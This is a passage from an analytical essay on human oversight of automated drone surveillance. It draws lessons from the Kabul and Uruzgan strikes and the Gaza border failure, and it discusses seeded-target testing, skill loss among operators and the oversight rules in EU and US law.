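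The first Americans to see the passengers at close range were the helicopter crews. They stopped firing when they noticed brightly colored clothing.

### The Kabul strike, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul's airport, a Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

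According to General Kenneth McKenzie's briefing, published by U.S. Central Command (2021), American forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in the previous 36 hours, many of which mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six Reapers were watching a compound linked to the Islamic State when Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The military followed the car for eight hours. Each aircraft could supply a separate view, but all of them were aimed using the same intelligence.

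It also shaped what people saw. Military documents obtained for *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) show that analysts thought a package contained explosives partly because someone handled it carefully, and thought an "erratic route" was an attempt to avoid cameras. Ahmadi had been driving colleagues to and from work, loading containers of water and collecting a laptop, which people also carry carefully. If harmless drivers do such things as often as bombers, eight hours of watching a driver do them provides no evidence that he is a bomber.

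Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, saw no reason to doubt the intelligence itself. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, Said located the error in connecting it to that particular house and car. There was evidence against the connection, and several groups of people held parts of it:

| Evidence against a strike | Who had it | Why it did not prevail |
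|---|---|---|
| Movements that fitted an ordinary working day | The strike team and its analysts | They interpreted them in the light of the warnings |
| Intelligence that the attack would come a day later | Military personnel, according to one witness | They feared losing the car |
| A child visible in the video two minutes before launch | The strike team | Nobody noticed |
| Children seen by a CIA drone | The CIA | The warning came after the launch |
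| Knowledge of what the car was carrying | Ahmadi's colleagues | The strike team was not in contact with them |

According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one. Analysts who reviewed the footage frame by frame concluded within two to three hours of the strike that it had killed three children. Reviewing the same video can therefore reveal what live viewers miss, but this review came too late to prevent the strike. Before the launch, support teams elsewhere could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

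The CIA's drone had its own camera and a separate chain of command. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency's warning arrived seconds before the missile hit. It is unclear whether the military had told the agency that it was about to fire. If it had not, the people watching the CIA's video would have had little reason to hurry.

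The most independent information took the longest to arrive. New York Times reporters interviewed more than a dozen of Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives and published their findings 12 days after the strike. The military acknowledged its mistake a week later.

The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to errors of execution, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and failures of communication. Said recommended sharing information more widely so that others could question the team's interpretation, but cautioned against generalizing from a strike carried out under such pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes that caution. The Uruzgan strike gives the critics some support, because there, too, the people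 who doubted the threat had little more than a chat window connecting them to the decision-makers.

### The Gaza border, October 2023

On the Gaza border, human observers depended on much the same cameras as the automated defenses. The Namibian's *They were Israel's 'eyes on the border'* describes Israeli soldiers spending hours a day watching live video from the fence and from balloons. Before October 7, 2023, they had reported Hamas members training several times a day, digging holes and placing explosives along the border, according to The Australian Jewish News. A sensor that detects people approaching a fence would probably not recognize such activity as preparation for an attack. An army inquiry described by Israel National News found that reports of unusual movements had reached division command, and the Institute for Defense Analyses faults military and intelligence leaders for not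 heeding the warnings. A former observer told a civilian inquiry covered by The Times of Israel that some cameras had worked poorly for long periods. During the attack, drones and snipers quickly disabled the remotely controlled cameras and weapons. One observer at Kissufim reported hundreds of gunmen storming the fence before they shot out the cameras, according to Anchorage Daily News' *The female soldiers who predicted Oct. 7* (2024). The observers could make judgments independently of the automated alarms, but they lost their view of the border when the cameras were disabled. The army and the Shin Bet security service later said that they had relied on technology at the expense of human sources, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*.

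### False reports and delay

More sources can also bring more errors. In Uruzgan, the intercepts and the Afghan soldiers' advice made a false belief more convincing. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike* linked the confirmation bias in Kabul to the volume of data and the number of threats people were tracking at once.

An example shows when this objection holds. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a threat, and that three sources with independent errors each report a threat in 70 percent of those scenes and in 5 percent of the harmless ones.

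| When the crew reports a threat | Threats reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| One source, working alone, reports it | 70 | 495 |
| Any of the three sources reports it | 97 | 1,412 |
| At least two of the three report it | 78 | 72 |

If three sources make errors independently, acting on a report from any of them produces nearly three times as many false reports as relying on one source. Waiting for two of the three to agree finds more threats than one source would and produces 85 percent fewer false reports. But if all three always make the same errors, every rule gives the same result as one source alone, with 70 threats found and 495 false reports.

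Requiring agreement means discarding a correct warning when only one source gives it. The screeners' message about distance and the CIA's warning were both such warnings. A sensible compromise is to require agreement before any irreversible action and to let one credible objection delay it.

Such a delay can be dangerous. The threat in Kabul was real, and the rocket attack on the airport came the next day, from a white Toyota according to the Times. Still, lack of time explains less than it might seem to. The military watched the Corolla for eight hours, and McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed. In Uruzgan, the screeners' doubts about the vehicles' route were in the chat more than an hour before the helicopters fired. That was early enough to affect the decision, but the doubts needed to reach the decision-maker more quickly.

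The balance is different in most civilian surveillance, because people usually respond to a report by sending someone to look. A team searching for a lost child can reasonably follow up a single doubtful sighting. Leaving an area because no one appears on the screen is riskier, so it may be worth taking a few minutes to phone someone who lives there.

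## Giving overseers their own evidence and testing whether they use it

Phoning a resident can settle one search, but a program that flies every day also needs routine ways to catch what the software fails to flag. Its operators need evidence that the software has not selected and a reason to examine it when there is no alarm. Most available measures provide only one of these.

### Video that the software has not selected

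The simplest measure is to send operators the picture as well as the alerts. A single police drone's link can usually carry the video. A wide-area camera records far too much to send in full, but it could send coarse previews. If imagery from ARGUS-IS compressed as well as the preview in *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are*, one preview of its full picture would take about 4.3 megabytes. Sending one every ten seconds would use little more than 1 percent of the drone's link. An operator could then notice a convoy parked in a district where nobody had opened a video window, though people on foot would probably not show up.

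Access alone doesn't make anyone look. Das and colleagues' participants often missed problems that were on the screen but that nobody announced.

Software can also warn operators when it cannot tell whether anything is there. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, already requires this of airport machines that search bags for explosives. They must sound an alarm when they detect explosives, and also when an item blocks detection or a bag is too dense to analyze. The drone detectors that found nobody in simulated dusk gave no such warning.

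A drone's software could measure brightness and contrast and warn the crew when they fall outside the range in which it works. This takes almost no bandwidth. It would not help with a camouflaged truck in bright sunshine, where both measurements would be within range. On a long winter night, the warning might stay on for hours, and crews would soon stop noticing it.

### Reviewing scenes without alerts

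The same regulation requires airport metal detectors to be able to flag a set percentage of people who caused no alarm. A drone program could similarly send a reviewer a random sample of clips in which the software reported nothing.

The main burden is time. Suppose the system raises no alert on 10,000 clips of 20 seconds each, and 20 of them contain a threat. Reviewing a random 5 percent takes nearly three hours and covers, on average, one of those threats, which the reviewer may well overlook too.

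Sampling finds many more missed threats if the program's staff know where its software is weak. If half of the missed threats are in 1,000 clips filmed at dusk, a reviewer who takes 400 clips from those and 100 from the rest will have about four missed threats in the sample instead of one. The other 100 clips are still worth watching because reviewing only dusk footage would miss failures at other times of day.

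Reviewing recordings usually comes too late for the person or vehicle in them. It is better for discovering that the software overlooks a certain kind of vehicle, though reviewers can find only threats they recognize.

### Judging before seeing the software's answer

Operators find it hard to ignore the software's marks once they have seen them. In Gotovac and colleagues' rescue images, a mark on one person seems to have kept many viewers from finding another person in the same scene. If the display hides the marks until the operator has searched, the operator's errors should depend less on the software's. Hiding the marks this way also gives the program a record of what operators find unaided, which makes the swap test by Alur and colleagues much easier to run.

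Holding back alerts causes delay. A person needs about 18 seconds to search one patch of ground, and a car at 60 km/h travels 300 meters in that time, so holding back an alert about a moving car would be foolish. A program could hide the marks only during slow searches or for a random sample of scenes, or it could pay a second person to search without them while the operator sees every alert immediately.

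Even then, people may abandon a correct answer when they see the software's, as the chatbot users in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment usually did. The system should therefore save the operator's first judgment, and someone else should investigate any threat that only the operator marked.

### A second detector or another kind of sensor

A second detector with an open-ended task, such as a vision-language model that looks for anything that might matter to the mission, could catch threats for which the first has no category. Shin's second model restored every urgent finding that the first had left out, though it worked from written descriptions. Such a model can check pictures all night without a drop in attention. If it runs on the ground, it needs the same video link as a human viewer. Running it on the drone takes little bandwidth, but the model has to be small enough to run there.

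False alerts could be a serious problem. Shin's model raised them in one of every eight harmless scenes. At that rate, a model that checked one picture every ten seconds would raise about 360 false alerts in an eight-hour shift.

A second detector may increase the number of threats found, but it doesn't give the operator independent information, because its findings become part of the automated report. Operators who trust two detectors may search even less than those who trust one. Two detectors that use the same dark picture will probably miss many of the same threats.

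Another kind of sensor can help where the picture is the problem. A radio receiver may detect a transmitter under a net that hides it from every camera, and sending a list of transmitters uses very little of the link's bandwidth. However, the receiver adds weight, power consumption and cost. Andersson and Othman's experiment suggests that people would use such information.

Combining the sensors carelessly can lose this benefit. Fusion software merges their readings into one track with one confidence score. If the receiver picks up a weak signal and the camera detector finds nothing, the combined score may stay below the alert threshold, and the operator sees an empty screen. Fusion may well be the best way to produce alerts, but operators should also be able to see what each sensor found. They also have to ask whether two findings are related, since the radio intercepts and the vehicles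 in Uruzgan may not have been.

### Seeded targets at airports

Ordinary records can't show how often operators catch silent misses, because they leave out threats that everyone overlooked. Testers can solve this by planting threats, called seeded targets.

Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that these systems typically add a threat to 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The regulation forbids any hint beforehand and requires a message when a screener misses a projected item.

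Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the images were hard enough, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 images on average.

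The same screeners also faced 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners with higher scores on projected images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But the screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones, so a score on projected images probably overstates how many real threats someone would find.

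The airport's machines didn't detect explosives automatically, so the screeners had to search every bag. The results therefore don't show how people perform when they can wait for alerts. Maguire and Dunn evaluated threat image projection for the FAA on a checked-baggage scanner that did detect explosives automatically, a setup much closer to the drone operator's situation.

### Seeded targets for drones

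A drone program can introduce a target at several points, and the choice determines what the test measures.

| Where testers add the target | What the test covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, such as an actor or a truck under a net | Camera direction, picture quality, software and operator | Expensive, and word may get around |
| In the video, before the detector processes it | Software and operator | The target may look artificial |
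| On the operator's screen, after detection | Operator only | The "misses" may be easier to see than real ones |

The last weakness also applies if testers hide the alert for a target that the software found. To measure how well operators catch real silent misses, testers need targets that the software failed to report. If it reports 90 percent of staged targets, testers must stage about 1,000 to get 100 misses. Showing operators recordings of earlier staged flights would make this much cheaper.

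Suppose operators find 30 of 100 seeded targets that the software did not report. Their estimated detection rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 percent. If the software reports 90 of every 100 threats, operators with this rate would raise the total detected to 93. If they had found none of the 100 seeded targets, their true rate would probably be below about 3 percent, because operators with a 3 percent chance of finding each target would find at least one target in about 95 percent of such tests.

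This calculation treats the 100 results as independent, which they may not be. If ten operators each had ten targets, the total of 30 could come from three operators who found all of theirs and seven who found none. Schuler and Yang's students split roughly this way, with some checking nearly always and others hardly ever. The test would also be too short to judge individuals, since the interval for someone who finds three of ten targets runs from 11 to 60 percent.

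The test also needs scenes without targets, because an operator who marks every scene will find every target. If operators find 30 percent of targets and wrongly mark 5 percent of harmless scenes, their detection sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1. It falls to about 0.3 if they wrongly mark 20 percent of harmless scenes, and to zero, which is no better than guessing, if they wrongly mark 30 percent.

Unrealistic targets can distort the result in either direction. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34 percent contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons. An inserted truck might likewise have a shadow pointing the wrong way, or stay sharp while compression blurs the ground around it.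 But a truck inserted where no real crew would park could make experienced operators look worse than they are, because they know not to spend much time searching there.

Familiar targets can also inflate scores. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, possibly because screeners had improved or because they had seen many of the images before. Where an airport projects complete images of bags, the regulation requires a collection large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months.

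Operators who know that a test is under way will also search harder. Even if they don't know, frequent seeded targets can change their behavior. An operator with a sensitivity of 2 who tries to make as few errors as possible finds less than 1 percent of threats when one scene in 1,000 contains a threat. If seeding raises the number to 29 in 1,000, about the rate at that airport, the same operator finds 22 percent. Seeding could therefore be a good way to keep operators alert, but a short trial with many targets would greatly overstate the share of threats they find on ordinary days.

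Testing on a live mission can be dangerous because a fake rocket launcher added to a military feed could lead to a real strike. Recordings and exercises in which nobody can fire are much safer, though operators may guess they are being tested.

### Keeping the ability to check

Operators also need enough practice to recognize a threat without the software's help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much practice and training to provide for people who check work alongside an automated checker. Skill fades without practice. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organization provides less practice and training, even though it bears the full cost of errors and foresees the loss of skill.

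| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from the model, not from measurements of real people. The model assumes that each source of evidence adds to the square of the detection sensitivity. The best checker contributes 16, human skill 0.48 and basic evidence 0.25, which gives a sensitivity of about 4.1. When the checker fails, only 0.73 remains, and the sensitivity falls to about 0.85.

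The better checker is still worth having. Over a long period that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the least informative checker. During a failure, staff can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would lift the detection rate at the start from 21.5 to 50.6 percent.

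In the model, an organization starts to rebuild its skills after a failure that everyone recognizes. A miss that nobody notices would not prompt this. The model also treats the human and automated evidence as independent, which is doubtful when both come from one camera. Its exact figures therefore don't apply to drones, but the incentive probably does. A police department with excellent software will find it hard to justify paying operators to practice searching without it.

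Gan and Gan also suggest a way to test whether people and software add to each other. An operator with a sensitivity of 1.5 and software with a sensitivity of 2 should reach 2.5 together if their evidence is independent and the operator uses it fully. If they reach only 2.1, they may be making the same errors, or the operator may be deferring too much to the software.

American nuclear regulators require reactor operators to stay in practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and must pass a yearly operating test. Drone operators could spend a few hours a month searching footage with the detection software switched off. If they used recordings, they wouldn't miss any real threats while practicing.

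### Evidence from colonoscopy

The closest real-world evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search live video of the bowel and software can mark possible growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one cancer or adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 percent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the 648 later ones.

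This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The total number of examinations nearly doubled, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result. Zhou also points out that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect what they find.

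The fall is harder to interpret because doctors who used the software in the study's later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate without it. A change in patients or a heavier workload could explain that, but so could a loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

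| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The trial can't rule out a modest decline, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. Together, the two studies make skill loss a reasonable concern for drone operators, but it remains uncertain how much skill they would lose, or whether they would lose any.

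### What the law requires an overseer to see

Rules on human oversight of AI are much less specific than the airport regulation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

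These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives August 2, 2028, as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Many surveillance drones will remain outside Article 14 even then. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. For civilian systems, the high-risk list includes software that authorities use to detect people in border control and software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The list may well not include a program that only marks cars for a police pilot.

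Article 14 does not require overseers to have a source of evidence apart from the system. There is a good argument that effective oversight requires some access to the raw feed, because an overseer who sees only alerts can hardly watch for threats the system missed. But the Act does not say so explicitly, and a regulator or court might accept less.

The Act's most demanding check is for remote biometric identification. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. Both people may look at the same picture. The rule applies only after the system has identified someone, so it does not cover people the system failed to recognize.

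The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The controls must be understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. The directive does not require a separate sensor or a second source, and it does not cover unarmed drones. It requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers. A military service could use that testing to measure how many planted targets operators find when the software reports nothing, but the directive does not specifically require this.
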